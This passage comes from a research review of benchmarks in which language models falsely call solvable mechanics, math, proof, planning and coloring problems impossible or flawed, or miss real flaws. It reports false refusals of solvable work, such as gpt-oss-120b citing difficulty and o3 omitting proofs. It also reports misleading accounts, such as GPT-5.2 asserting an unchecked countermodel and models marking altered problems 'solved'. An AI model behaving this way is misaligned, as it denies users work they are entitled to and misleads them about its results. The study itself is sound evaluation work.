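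In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that matches this. The broken version is identical except that the gauge shows the same end 2.84 mm lower. Other broken problems involve a load beyond the point of collapse, a disk spinning faster than its burst speed, and a joint described as tight although a test has loosened it.

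The basic prompt did not mention flaws, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Ten of the 14 models rejected none of the 30 valid problems. GPT-5.5 rejected one, Gemini 3.1 Pro three and Gemini 3.8 Flash four. The remaining model, gpt-oss-120b, made the 14 difficulty-based rejections described earlier. Yang and Wang do not give reasons for the other eight rejections, some of which may also have been admissions of difficulty.

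They also ran 13 of the models on 20 easier pairs, each on a single topic, and none of the models, not even gpt-oss-120b, rejected a valid problem. This is consistent with models rejecting valid problems more often when the problems are harder. However, the prompt for the harder set stated that no tools were available, which may have encouraged gpt-oss-120b to complain about calculating by hand.

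Models that were weaker at solving problems did not always make false rejections. On a separate set of 25 hard problems, GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models solved between 15 and 17. The seven models that solved at least 22 made no false rejections, but neither did Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5, which solved 19, 13 and 0 problems respectively.

Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, solved nearly all the valid problems and rejected none of them. They failed to reject a broken problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but 11 went on to solve a corrected problem and reported "solved". In eight of these, the model set the contradictory gauge reading aside and solved the rest.

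### Warning that a problem may be flawed

For nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang also tried a prompt with a warning, in which they told the model to check the problem and not to solve a flawed one. They also replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The models other than gpt-oss-120b rejected 78 of 117 broken problems without the warning and 111 with it. Their false rejections of solvable problems rose from none to 11 of 117, spread over five models.

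At these rates, a warned model's claims that a problem is broken would be correct about 91% of the time if half of all problems were broken, but only about 17% of the time if 2% were. The rates are rough because they come from only nine different valid problems. The warning did less harm on the 20 easier pairs. With it, the same models, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not tested on these pairs, rejected 224 of 240 broken problems, up from 136 without it, and wrongly rejected four valid ones, up from none.

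Yang and Wang then tested each part of the prompt separately on five Anthropic models, using the same nine pairs. With either the instruction to check or the new status field alone, the models rejected 43 of the 45 broken problems and none of the solvable ones. In the earlier runs without a warning, they had rejected 18 of the broken problems. The tests took place more than a day apart and the models' behavior varies between runs, so the results don't show how much each part contributes.

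Yang and Wang later ran a better-controlled test of the status field, giving four models all 30 pairs with "cannot solve" and with "flawed" over the same period. With the new field, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each rejected all 30 broken problems, up from 12 and 9, and Sonnet 5 rejected 15 of 16, up from none. All three increases were statistically significant. Three models also solved fewer valid problems, though not the same three that rejected more broken ones. The table shows the results for the valid problems. Its last column covers every reply that neither solved the problem nor rejected it.

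| Model | Valid problems | Solved: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Falsely rejected | Wrong or missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 6 → 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 5 → 7 |

Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 together solved 13 fewer valid problems with the "flawed" field than without it. False rejections rose from one to four, while wrong or missing answers rose by ten. So false rejections account for about a quarter of the net fall overall, and for none of it in Sonnet 5.5.

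It is unclear why the field would lead to more wrong answers, and chance may explain part of the change. Each model had only one run per format, and runs can differ a lot. With the "cannot solve" field, Opus 5 rejected 12 broken problems in this test but 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs.

The four false rejections are still stronger evidence of false impossibility claims than those under the basic prompt, because "flawed" can only describe the problem, whereas "cannot solve" can also describe the model's own inability.

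### The opposite error is more common

Models miss many broken problems in all these benchmarks. On Yang and Wang's 30 pairs, the 13 models other than gpt-oss-120b failed to reject the broken problem in 111 of 390 cases (28%) and rejected the valid one in 8 of 390 (2%).

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same tendency across a much wider range of questions. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and mainly measures how often models abstain on them. Abstention rates for the 2024 models they tested ranged from almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset, to almost 100% on a set of questions with no known answer. For mathematics and science, they paired each original question with a broken copy that left out all the context before the final question. This removes far more than the single condition removed in ReliableMath, yet models often invented the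 missing facts and gave a definite answer.

Training for long reasoning made models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, including in mathematics and science. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of broken word problems.

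On answerable questions, Kirichenko and colleagues report that models "generally exhibit high abstention precision", meaning that most abstentions were appropriate. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised detection without significantly lowering precision. Converting precision into a false-claim rate also requires the detection rate D and the share of broken problems b. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision P gives

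F = D × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P.

If half the questions are broken and the model detects 60% of them, a precision of 95% means it wrongly flags 3.2% of the solvable questions, and a precision of 90% means it wrongly flags 6.7%. "High" precision can therefore correspond to quite different error rates. For AbstentionBench, a rate calculated this way would also count honest replies such as "I don't know", so it would be an upper limit on the rate of false impossibility claims.

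Research-level mathematics shows the same weakness. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of new problems collected from mathematicians. It includes 340 valid problems, mostly at graduate or research level, and 99 broken ones. The broken problems are submissions that failed quality control because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. They have no matching valid versions, but their flaws are mathematicians' own unintentional mistakes, which may resemble the flaws in real use more closely than planted ones do.

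A model gets credit on a broken problem only if it diagnoses the flaw. The best of 11 models, GLM-5, did so in 49.5% of its replies. The rate was 43.1% for GPT-5, 26.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% for Qwen3-235B. Replies varied between attempts, and GLM-5 diagnosed 73.7% of the flaws at least once in three attempts. More computation raised scores on the valid problems but had no similar effect on the broken ones.

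The main results do not show how often these models rejected valid problems, because Son and colleagues score those problems by whether the final answer matches the key, and a false claim of impossibility counts as an ordinary error. This makes GLM-5's lead in detecting flawed problems hard to interpret. It solved only 9.6% of the hard valid problems, against 30.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and its high detection score may reflect either skill or a greater tendency to call any difficult problem flawed.

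### What judge models miss

Most of these studies use a language model to label free-text replies. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Llama-3.3-70B labels each response by whether the solver ended up treating the problem as solvable. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 93 of 100 responses. The smaller judge in AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 8B, was 88% accurate on a hand-labeled sample.

Such accuracy may be enough to measure detection, but false claims are rare, so a few labeling errors can outnumber them. Suppose a model makes false claims on 2% of 313 solvable problems (about six), and the judge misreads 5% of the other replies as false claims (about 15). The measured rate would be almost 7%, and most of the false claims counted would be the judge's mistakes. It is unknown whether the real judges err in this direction, because an overall agreement rate does not separate replies wrongly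 labeled "unsolvable" from those wrongly labeled "solved".

Labeling only the final verdict also misses false claims that a model makes earlier in the reply. The Anthropic models in Yang and Wang's study often stated a flaw, repaired the problem and reported it as solved. A model could do the same with a valid problem by wrongly claiming that two conditions conflict, dropping one and answering the altered question. The judge in the multilingual study would label that reply "solved", because it does not conclude that the problem is unsolvable. ReliableMath and Soohak would count it as a wrong answer, or as a right one if the dropped condition didn't affect the result. None of these benchmarks counts such a reply as a false claim, which probably lowers any false-claim rates they report.

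Yang and Wang use a program to read the status field, so their main counts don't depend on a judge. They use AI raters separately to label what each reply says about the flaw. Two raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, sorted 232 missed flaws into three classes. They agreed on 94%, and a third model settled the disagreements. No human expert checked these labels. Applying the same method to replies on valid problems would show how often models invent a flaw and then answer anyway.

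### The measured rates

The table lists the false-claim rates reported as numbers for these benchmarks. All of them come from Yang and Wang, who ran the models between 28 September and 1 October 2026. Each rate is the number of false rejections divided by the number of valid problems. The "label" prompt includes only the "flawed" status field, and the "check" prompt adds an instruction to look for flaws.

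| Problem set | Prompt | Date (2026) | Model | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mechanics | Plain | September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4/30 (13%) |
| | | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3/30 (10%) |
| | | | GPT-5.5 | 1/30 (3%) |
| | | | gpt-oss-120b | 14/30 (47%), all citing difficulty |
| | | | Ten other models | 0/30 each |
| Hard mechanics, nine pairs | Check | September | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Haiku 4.5 | 3/9 each (33%) |
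| | | | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 | 2/9 each (22%) |
| | | | Opus 4.8 | 1/9 (11%) |
| | | | gpt-oss-120b | 5/9 (56%) |
| | | | Eight other models | 0/9 each |
| Easier mechanics | Plain | September | 13 models | 0/20 each (Haiku 4.5: 0/19) |
| Easier mechanics | Check | September | gpt-oss-120b | 8/20 (40%) |
| | | | Haiku 4.5 | 2/20 (10%) |
| | | | GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6-Sol | 1/20 each (5%) |
| | | | Nine other models | 0/20 each |
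| Hard mechanics, retest | Plain | 30 September to 1 October | Sonnet 5.5 | 1/30 (3%) |
| | | | Opus 5, Opus 4.8 | 0/30 each |
| | | | Sonnet 5 | 0/16 |
| Hard mechanics, retest | Label | 30 September to 1 October | Sonnet 5 | 3/29 (10%) |
| | | | Opus 4.8 | 2/30 (7%) |
| | | | Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 | 0/30 each |
| Hard mechanics, nine pairs | Instruction only, or label only | 30 September | Five Anthropic models | 0/9 each |

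ReliableMath has no entry because it counts false claims of unsolvability together with wrong answers, and Soohak's main results don't separate them either. AbstentionBench emphasizes detection and counts all forms of abstention together. The multilingual study measures the rate of false claims but reports it only in a chart. Tasks that a program can check provide some further figures, such as a false-claim rate of 11.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

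The many zeros in the table are encouraging but imprecise estimates. For a model that rejects none of 30 valid problems, the 95% confidence interval for the false-claim rate extends to 11%. In the earlier example with 2% of problems broken, the model needed a false-claim rate below 0.14% to reach 90% precision. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets that standard would require about 2,100 solvable problems with no false claims, nearly seven times as many as ReliableMath contains.

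## Experiments that add redundant or irrelevant information

Experimenters can also look for false impossibility claims by adding unneeded facts to a solvable problem. The problem still has a determined answer, so "not enough information" is always the wrong reply, and the experiment needs no unsolvable version for comparison. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023, and the extra facts usually lower accuracy, often by a lot. However, almost all the experiments score only the final answer, so they give good evidence that models get distracted but very little on how often a distracted model claims that data are missing.

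### Word problems with extra sentences

Two early tests added irrelevant information to the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and accuracy fell in both. GSM-IC (2023) used templates to insert sentences about details like a person's age, height or shoe size. The NoOp test in GSM-Symbolic (2024) added statements that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, object that template sentences are too easy to ignore, because a solver can learn that certain topics never matter. They had a language model write distractors about things already in the story. In one of their problems, Albert eats two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 slices each, and the answer is 48 with or without the added fact that a medium pizza has 12 slices.

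Reasoning models from 2025 also lose accuracy on such problems. In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added distractors to word problems in Bangla. Some gave quantities belonging to another person, some gave other measurements of the same objects, and some described events that had no effect, such as a cancelled plan. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers had not changed. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, fell from 88.0% to 70.5% on one set of problems and from 81.1% to 66.9% on another, while its replies nearly doubled in length.

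Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested four small models on mathematics problems with diagrams. They placed up to four unrelated figures or handwritten formulas around the diagram, or added irrelevant sentences to the question. Extra figures and extra sentences both lowered accuracy, but only the sentences made the reasoning longer.

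Neither study shows how often models wrongly claim that a problem is unsolvable or underdetermined. Al Nazi and colleagues break errors down by the kind of distractor, and find that other people's quantities hurt accuracy most, but they don't separate the kinds of wrong reply. Bae and colleagues measure only accuracy and response length. Both studies score a claim of missing data the same as a wrong number. For Qwen3-8B, a reply cut off by the output limit would also be scored that way.

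### Proof trees

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* because they read some of the failed replies. Their program builds each problem backwards from its answer. It starts with a conclusion such as "Lindsay has 13 apples", picks an arithmetic rule that would yield it, and then does the same for each of the rule's premises. The facts left at the end become the problem.

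In the Lindsay example, 13 statements about 17 people determine the answer. For instance, Courtney has 14 more apples than Peggie, and Ida has 31. In the next statement, the number of apples Peggie has "more than" Courtney equals the number Amy has "more than" Ida. That number is −14, so Amy has 17. Several more steps like this give Lindsay's number.

The program then adds distractors. Some are irrelevant people, with facts copied from the original proof under new names. Others are irrelevant sentences about somebody's age, marriage or temperament. The table shows scores in percent, with 20 problems per condition and five attempts at each problem. The last column is the average of the seven models.

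| Irrelevant people | Irrelevant sentences | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 58 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 48 |
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 34 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 55 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 14 |

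Malek and colleagues list failures that include incorrect solutions, incomplete proofs and claims that a proof is impossible. In their example of an impossibility claim, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote equations for several people's blueberries, said there was not enough information to determine how many Yesenia had, and suggested that the problem might contain an error. The example shows that a model can falsely claim impossibility when a problem contains extra facts, but Malek and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurred.

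The scores would miss many such claims anyway, because they are "pass@5" scores, which normally count a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model could claim in four of the five attempts that data were missing and still get full credit.

### Ontology proofs

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, varied the amount of irrelevant material more widely. They used ontologies, which are formal collections of statements, called axioms, about how concepts relate, such as "every graduate is a student". They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a conclusion from the medical ontology Snomed CT, the axioms needed to prove it, and other axioms on similar subjects. The model had to list the axioms it used, simplify them and write out a proof, which a program checked.

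| Unneeded axioms per needed one | Well-formed replies | Overlap with the needed axioms | Valid proofs among well-formed replies | Valid proofs among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 81% | 95% | 73% | 59% |
| 10 | 78% | 88% | 64% | 50% |
| 20 | 62% | 79% | 56% | 35% |

The share of malformed replies rose from 8% to 38%. A reply that only called the conclusion unprovable would count as malformed because it would lack the required sections, but so would a long attempt cut off at the limit of 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Yang, Chen and Sattler do not sort the malformed replies, so false claims of unprovability could account for all of them or none. When they doubled the limit, the share of well-formed replies rose only from 84.0% to 85.4%, but they tested this on axioms written in plain English with one unneeded axiom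 per needed one. Running out of space is less likely there than with 20 unneeded axioms per needed one.

A separate test asked o4-mini directly whether the axioms were enough to prove the conclusion. In half the cases, the researchers had removed between one and four needed axioms. The model's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was about 0.93. Its false-claim rate, the share of complete sets it called incomplete, was therefore between zero and about 13%, depending on how many of its errors were of that kind.

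### DNR Bench

Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025) describe the "Redundant" category of *DNR Bench* as a test of whether models can filter out redundant details and focus on the core question. In their example, someone stands in front of a fridge, makes a series of turns and steps, and asks what was in the fridge. The question has no answer, and the judging model marks any attempt to answer it as wrong. Despite its name, then, the category does not test models on solvable problems with extra facts.

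The category therefore measures the opposite error, treating an unanswerable question as answerable. GPT-4o was right on all 25 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 was right on none without instructions and on 76% when told to say so if a question was unanswerable. Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add a score of 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the conference version of the paper.

Another category, "Indifferent", is more relevant. Its prompts describe a difficult technical problem that somebody else is working on, then end with an easy question, such as how the model has been lately. GPT-4o responded properly to 84% of these prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 80%. When Hashemi and colleagues added instructions to say so if the question was unanswerable or unsolvable, or if the prompt didn't ask anything, the scores fell to 8% and 4%.

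In one reply, GPT-4o stated that the message did not ask any question, although it ended with "how are you?" This resembles a false impossibility claim, and the combination of irrelevant material with permission to object seems to have produced it. However, "how are you?" has no determined answer in the way a mathematics problem does. The scores also do not separate replies like this one from other failures, and most of the other models did as well or better with the instructions.

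### Reading tasks

A system that answers questions from documents usually retrieves several passages, only a few of them relevant, and has to judge whether they contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures that occur because the text lacks the answer from failures that occur because the model doesn't use it. According to the summary in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), large models tend to answer wrongly when the text is insufficient, whereas small models abstain or answer wrongly even when it is sufficient. The finding about small models is the relevant one here, but a model can abstain without claiming that the text is insufficient.

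Jain and Garimella tested that claim directly by asking models to label text as sufficient or insufficient. One of their datasets, MuSiQue-Ans, has questions that take two to four steps to answer, each with 20 passages. GPT-4o, using a prompt from Joren and colleagues, gave the right label 64.9% of the time. Jain and Garimella describe this dataset as containing only answerable questions. If all the passages were present, GPT-4o wrongly called sufficient text insufficient about 35% of the time, which would be one of the highest false-claim rates measured for a general model. But they also removed passages to create insufficient examples for their multi-step datasets. If the score includes some of those examples, part of the 35% may be cases where GPT-4o called insufficient text sufficient.

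Even a true rate of 35% would not show that the irrelevant passages caused the errors, because the questions are hard and Jain and Garimella had removed those that GPT-4o could answer from memory. In another of their examples, the text explains that a scheme lets local authorities keep part of the business rates they collect. The model misses the simple inference about the scheme's purpose and calls the text insufficient to answer a question about it.

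Pavlíček and colleagues found that a larger model can be more likely to withhold judgment. They gave models 300 claims to check, each with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, mixed with passages about other claims. "Not enough information" was one of the four possible verdicts. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while a model from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

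Some of the claims did lack evidence, so not every refusal was a mistake. But the larger model's total fell by 30, when it should have risen if the extra refusals had mostly been correct. Many of those refusals probably replaced verdicts that the smaller model got right. All the packets contained unrelated passages, so the comparison doesn't show whether those passages caused the refusals.

### Why extra facts might lead to the claim

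The simpler explanation for much of the lost accuracy is probably that models use the distractors. In one part of their study, Bae and colleagues asked models to classify the main object in a photograph and counted the visual details that Qwen3's reasoning mentioned. When more than half of these details came from distractors, accuracy was close to zero, and when less than a fifth did, it was above 97%. Preventing the final answer from drawing on the distractor details raised accuracy, which suggests that they influenced the answer. This explains wrong answers well, but not claims that information is missing, since a model that has found a use for every fact has no reason to make them.

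Yang, Li and colleagues point out that most collections of word problems contain only necessary information. Training on them could lead a model to treat every fact as part of the solution. The model might then take an irrelevant fact as a sign that related information is missing, and wrongly call the problem underdetermined.

One of o1's replies to Malek and colleagues shows this expectation. The model had narrowed Gregorio's final number of onions to 21 or 35, and it chose 35 because an irrelevant sentence gave his age as 35, which it called "very likely a hint". The expectation led o1 to give an answer rather than claim that data were missing. In another reply, o1 ignored the personalities and marriages because they had no effect on the count. If this mechanism does cause false claims, it should do so mainly when the distractors seem relevant.

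A second candidate is counting unknowns against equations, which would mislead a model on the Lindsay problem. The problem concerns 17 people, but its 13 statements give only 12 equations for how many apples each has at the end, because two of them combine to give Dian's total. That is five equations too few to determine everyone's number. For example, the statements fix only the difference between Courtney's and Peggie's numbers. But they do determine that Lindsay has exactly 13 apples. Adding a copy of the facts about 17 other people doubles the shortfall to ten without changing her answer.

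Gemini's reply about Yesenia looks like this mistake because it lists equations and then calls them insufficient. The scores are also consistent with it. Going from one irrelevant person to six lowered the average from 48% to 21%. Adding 60 sentences about age and temperament, which add no equations, lowered it only to 34%. But the extra people also give a model many more quantities to track, which alone could explain the difference. And counting cannot explain o4-mini's decline on ontology proofs, which contain no numerical unknowns.

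Adding redundant facts would better test whether false claims come from counting equations and unknowns. In the x + y example from the beginning, adding 3x + 3y = 30 to 2x + 2y = 20 gives two equations for two unknowns, so a solver who merely counts should stop objecting. If counting is the cause, redundant facts should reduce false claims, while irrelevant unknowns should increase them. The experiments described here add only irrelevant facts, so they do not make this comparison. However, Yang and Wang's valid beam problem contains a redundant gauge reading, and most of their models rejected none of the valid problems, so a redundant fact does not always lead to a false claim, at least from recent models.

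The third possible explanation is that the model loses track of a needed fact among the others. It would then be correct to say that the remaining facts don't determine the answer. There is good evidence that models lose track of facts. The overlap between the axioms o4-mini listed and those it needed fell from 99% to 79% as the number of irrelevant axioms grew. In one of Malek and colleagues' examples, o1 missed the statement that Novella gave away three oranges and continued with 8 instead of 5.

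Overlooking a fact can lead to a wrong answer or a claim of missing data, depending on the fact. A solver of the Lindsay problem who overlooks the seven apples that Prudence gives Dian can still calculate an answer, but gets 6 apples for Lindsay instead of 13. Overlooking any of the other 12 statements leaves her number undetermined. An otherwise careful solver who overlooked one of the 13 statements at random would therefore usually conclude that information was missing rather than reach a wrong number.

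If this mechanism is right, checking the text a second time should also help, and Jain and Garimella's method includes such a check. The method first asks Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, five times what information might be missing. GPT-4o then checks whether the text really lacks the information named in the most representative answer. This check corrected up to 37% of the errors left by the first step. That result is consistent with the smaller model losing track of facts in the text, but it could also reflect that GPT-4o is a much stronger model.

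Of the three, losing facts has the most support, because researchers have measured it directly and it leads naturally to the claim that a problem is unsolvable or underdetermined. But researchers have not yet observed lost facts leading to false claims often enough in experiments to show that this is the usual cause.

### Whether the extra sentence changes the question

People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader who finds an apparently irrelevant sentence in a question may look for an interpretation that makes it relevant. Under that interpretation, the question may really lack necessary information. If so, some of the claims that these experiments count as false are reasonable replies to badly written questions.

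Some published problems support the objection. In one by Yang, Li and colleagues, the data imply that Mark has 35 flowers, and an added sentence gives him half as many trees. That makes 17.5 trees, so if trees come only in whole numbers, a model would be right to call the problem contradictory. In a GSM-IC problem they quote, Jessica is 24 and Claire is 18, and the added sentence makes Claire's father 32. He would have been 14 when she was born, which is possible but odd enough to suggest a misprint.

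The proof trees depend on how "the difference between" two people's apples is read. Malek and colleagues' program treats it as a number that can be negative, but in ordinary English it can also mean just the size of the gap. A reader who takes it that way could conclude that Amy, who differs from Ida by 14, has either 17 apples or 45. The same ambiguity left o1 with two possible totals for Gregorio. If the difference is only the size of the gap, several answers fit the data, and "insufficient information" may be a fair reply. Gemini's reply about Yesenia, the clearest false claim in these experiments, comes from this family of problems. But the ambiguity is present with or without distractors, so it cannot explain why performance gets worse as more distractors are added.

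A checker's score can also depend heavily on how strictly it reads the text. When Jain and Garimella told their checker to reject inferences and require explicit statements, its accuracy on FaithEval, a test of faithfulness to a given text, rose from 57.6% to 90.2%. The part of FaithEval they used contains only insufficient passages, so stricter reading could hardly lower accuracy. The same strictness would produce more false claims of insufficiency on passages that are sufficient.

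The objection applies only where the added sentence gives the question a different plausible meaning. Stating the size of a medium pizza does not do that when Albert eats only large and small ones. The objection also does not apply to formal axioms, whose meanings stay fixed when irrelevant axioms are added, yet o4-mini produced far fewer valid proofs as the number of irrelevant axioms grew. Bae and colleagues also told models to identify the main object in a photograph and reason only from its own features. This should have helped a lot if the models had simply misunderstood what to focus on, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

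An experimenter could remove most of the doubt by telling the model that some facts may be irrelevant and by recording "contradictory" and "not enough information" as separate answers. The answers need separating because a sentence like the one about Mark's trees can justify only "contradictory".

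## Proofs, plans and puzzles that a program can check

Disputes about how to read a question mostly disappear when a program can settle whether it has a solution. There are 65,536 ways to give eight points one of four colors each, so a computer can try them all almost instantly and determine whether any obeys the rules. If one does, a model that answers "impossible" is wrong, and nobody has to trust a second model's judgment to establish that. A program can also check the support a model gives for its answer, such as a plan, a proof or a countermodel.

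Experimenters also have unusual control over these tasks. They can rename everything in a problem without changing its logic, or change only one condition, and then see which change leads to a false claim. But the problems are artificial, so error rates on them may not carry over to the questions people ordinarily ask.

### False countermodels

ProofGrid, a benchmark suite by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, tests whether models can write, check and repair formal proofs. In its PL3 proof-writing task, a model receives premises and a conclusion in propositional logic and has to write a proof in a very small formal language. Most lines of the proof state that one formula follows from a few others, and a program checks each of these steps. All 300 problems in the task are provable, so any claim that a conclusion does not follow is false. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the conclusions, OpenAI's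 GPT-5.2 proved 53%, and OpenAI's older o3 proved 22%.

On problem 12, GPT-5.2 replied that no proof was possible because the argument "is not valid". It offered a countermodel that gave a truth value to each of 13 basic statements. It correctly showed that these values make the conclusion false, but asserted that they make all the premises true without working through any of them. Because the conclusion does follow from the premises, at least one premise must be false under those values.

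A smaller invented example shows how to check such a claim. The premises are "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r", and the conclusion is r. A solver says that r does not follow and offers a countermodel in which p is false, q is true and r is false.

| Formula | Value under the countermodel | Value it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Premise: p or q | true, because q is true | true |
| Premise: if p then r | true, because p is false | true |
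| Premise: if q then r | false, because q is true and r is false | true |
| Conclusion: r | false | false |

The countermodel fails on the third premise. A solver who checked only the conclusion and the first two premises would have accepted it. Trying to repair it leads to a proof that r follows. If r is false, the second premise requires p to be false and the third requires q to be false, so the first premise fails. GPT-5.2 could have caught its error by checking the countermodel, which takes one short calculation per formula and is usually much less work than finding a proof.

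On problem 15, o3 also returned an empty proof, but with a different explanation: "Proof deliberately omitted: problem too complex to resolve within given constraints". Here o3 admitted a limit without denying that a proof exists. On problem 18, it wrote that a short proof was impossible because of "the extremely intricate web of the 24 premises", and that a full one would take several hundred lines. Gemini 3.1 proved the same conclusion in fewer than 50 steps. This reply is harder to classify, because o3 did not call the conclusion unprovable but was badly wrong about how long a proof had to be. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that o3 often cannot distinguish what is very hard for it from what is objectively very hard.

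The proof checker logs both false countermodels and admissions of defeat as parsing errors, because a proof that is empty or contains only comments breaks the rules of the language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou do not count the two separately. They report that o3 made over three times as many parsing errors as logical errors, and that many of the parsing errors were not real syntax mistakes. From a quick review, they judge that o3 is the model that most often recognizes it has no working solution. Almost all of the parsing errors by xAI's Grok-4, however, were real syntax mistakes. Gemini 3.1 made only three parsing errors in 300 proofs, so it gave a false countermodel in place of a proof at most 1% of the time.

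### Block-stacking under other names

ProofGrid contains only provable problems, so it cannot show how often a claim of impossibility is right. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), an older study of planning, includes both solvable and unsolvable problems. It tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which OpenAI said at launch could identify unsolvable problems. The task was to move three to five blocks into a required arrangement in 2 to 16 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, found a plan for all 600 solvable problems, in about a tenth of a second each.

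Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the solvable problems unsolvable by adding a requirement that one block sit on another, chosen so that no arrangement could meet the whole goal. For example, a block cannot sit directly on two different blocks at once. They described the rules in a formal planning language so that the model could not reinterpret "on" to mean "somewhere above". They also wrote an obfuscated version that replaced the names of the objects and actions with random strings. The logic stayed the same, but the model could no longer rely on knowing how blocks behave.

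| Version | Solvable, called impossible | Unsolvable, called impossible | Unsolvable, empty plan | Unsolvable, full but faulty plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 27% | 19% | 54% |
| Obfuscated | 11.5% | 16% | 5% | 79% |

On the obfuscated version, there were 69 false claims (11.5% of 600) and 16 true ones (16% of 100), so 16 of the 85 claims, or 19%, were true. On the plain version, all 27 claims were true.

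Precision was low partly because only one in seven problems was unsolvable. With equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems, precision at the same rates would have been 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The gap between 16% and 11.5% is also small enough that chance could explain it (p ≈ 0.2). On the obfuscated problems, then, a user could infer almost nothing about whether a plan existed from o1-preview's claim that it was impossible.

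This is also close to a direct test of the prediction that a solver makes more false claims when its chance of success is lower. The two versions contain logically identical problems, but the obfuscated version makes them harder to recognize. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the first write-up of the study, reports that o1-preview solved 587 of 600 problems in the plain version and 224 of 600 in the obfuscated one. The model's false claims rose from none in the plain version to 69 in the obfuscated one. The test isn't perfectly controlled, because only the prompt used to count false claims on the obfuscated version contained a worked example.

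Low ability alone does not produce false claims of impossibility, however. The ordinary language models in the study solved at most 62.6% of the plain problems and fewer than 5% of the obfuscated ones, yet they almost never called a problem impossible, rightly or wrongly, and wrote out a plan instead. Weak solvers make false claims only if they have learned to declare problems impossible, and o1-preview seems to have learned to do this without much ability to tell when it was appropriate.

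### Constraints that the models invented

Later reasoning models make false claims on a different puzzle, graph coloring. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) traced many of these claims to a cause. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to color every vertex, using a limited number of colors, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. In a second wording of the same problems, people at a party choose shirts so that no two friends wear the same color.

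Suppose four people stand in a ring, each is friends only with the two beside them, and friends must wear different shirt colors. Two colors are enough, because the people can alternate. If a solver mistakenly treats two people on opposite sides of the ring as friends, there are now three mutual friends who need three different colors. The solver will then conclude that two colors cannot work, which is valid reasoning from a constraint that the original problem does not contain.

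An invented constraint can make a solvable problem look contradictory but not underdetermined, while a lost fact can make it look underdetermined but not contradictory. So the type of false claim is a clue to which of the two happened.

Heyman and Zylberberg tested six models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On the easiest problems, with four vertices and two colors, the models made no false claims of impossibility in 3,600 replies to colorable graphs. The main set contained 500 random graphs with eight vertices and four colors, of which 306 were colorable. Each model was given each graph five times in each wording, which gives 1,530 replies to colorable graphs per wording. The table shows four cases for which the study gives counts. The last column counts the false claims that would have been true if the edges the model invented had existed.

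| Model and wording | Vertices | False "impossible" replies | Explained by invented edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, graph | 8 | 39 of 1,530 (2.5%) | 33 of 39 (85%) |
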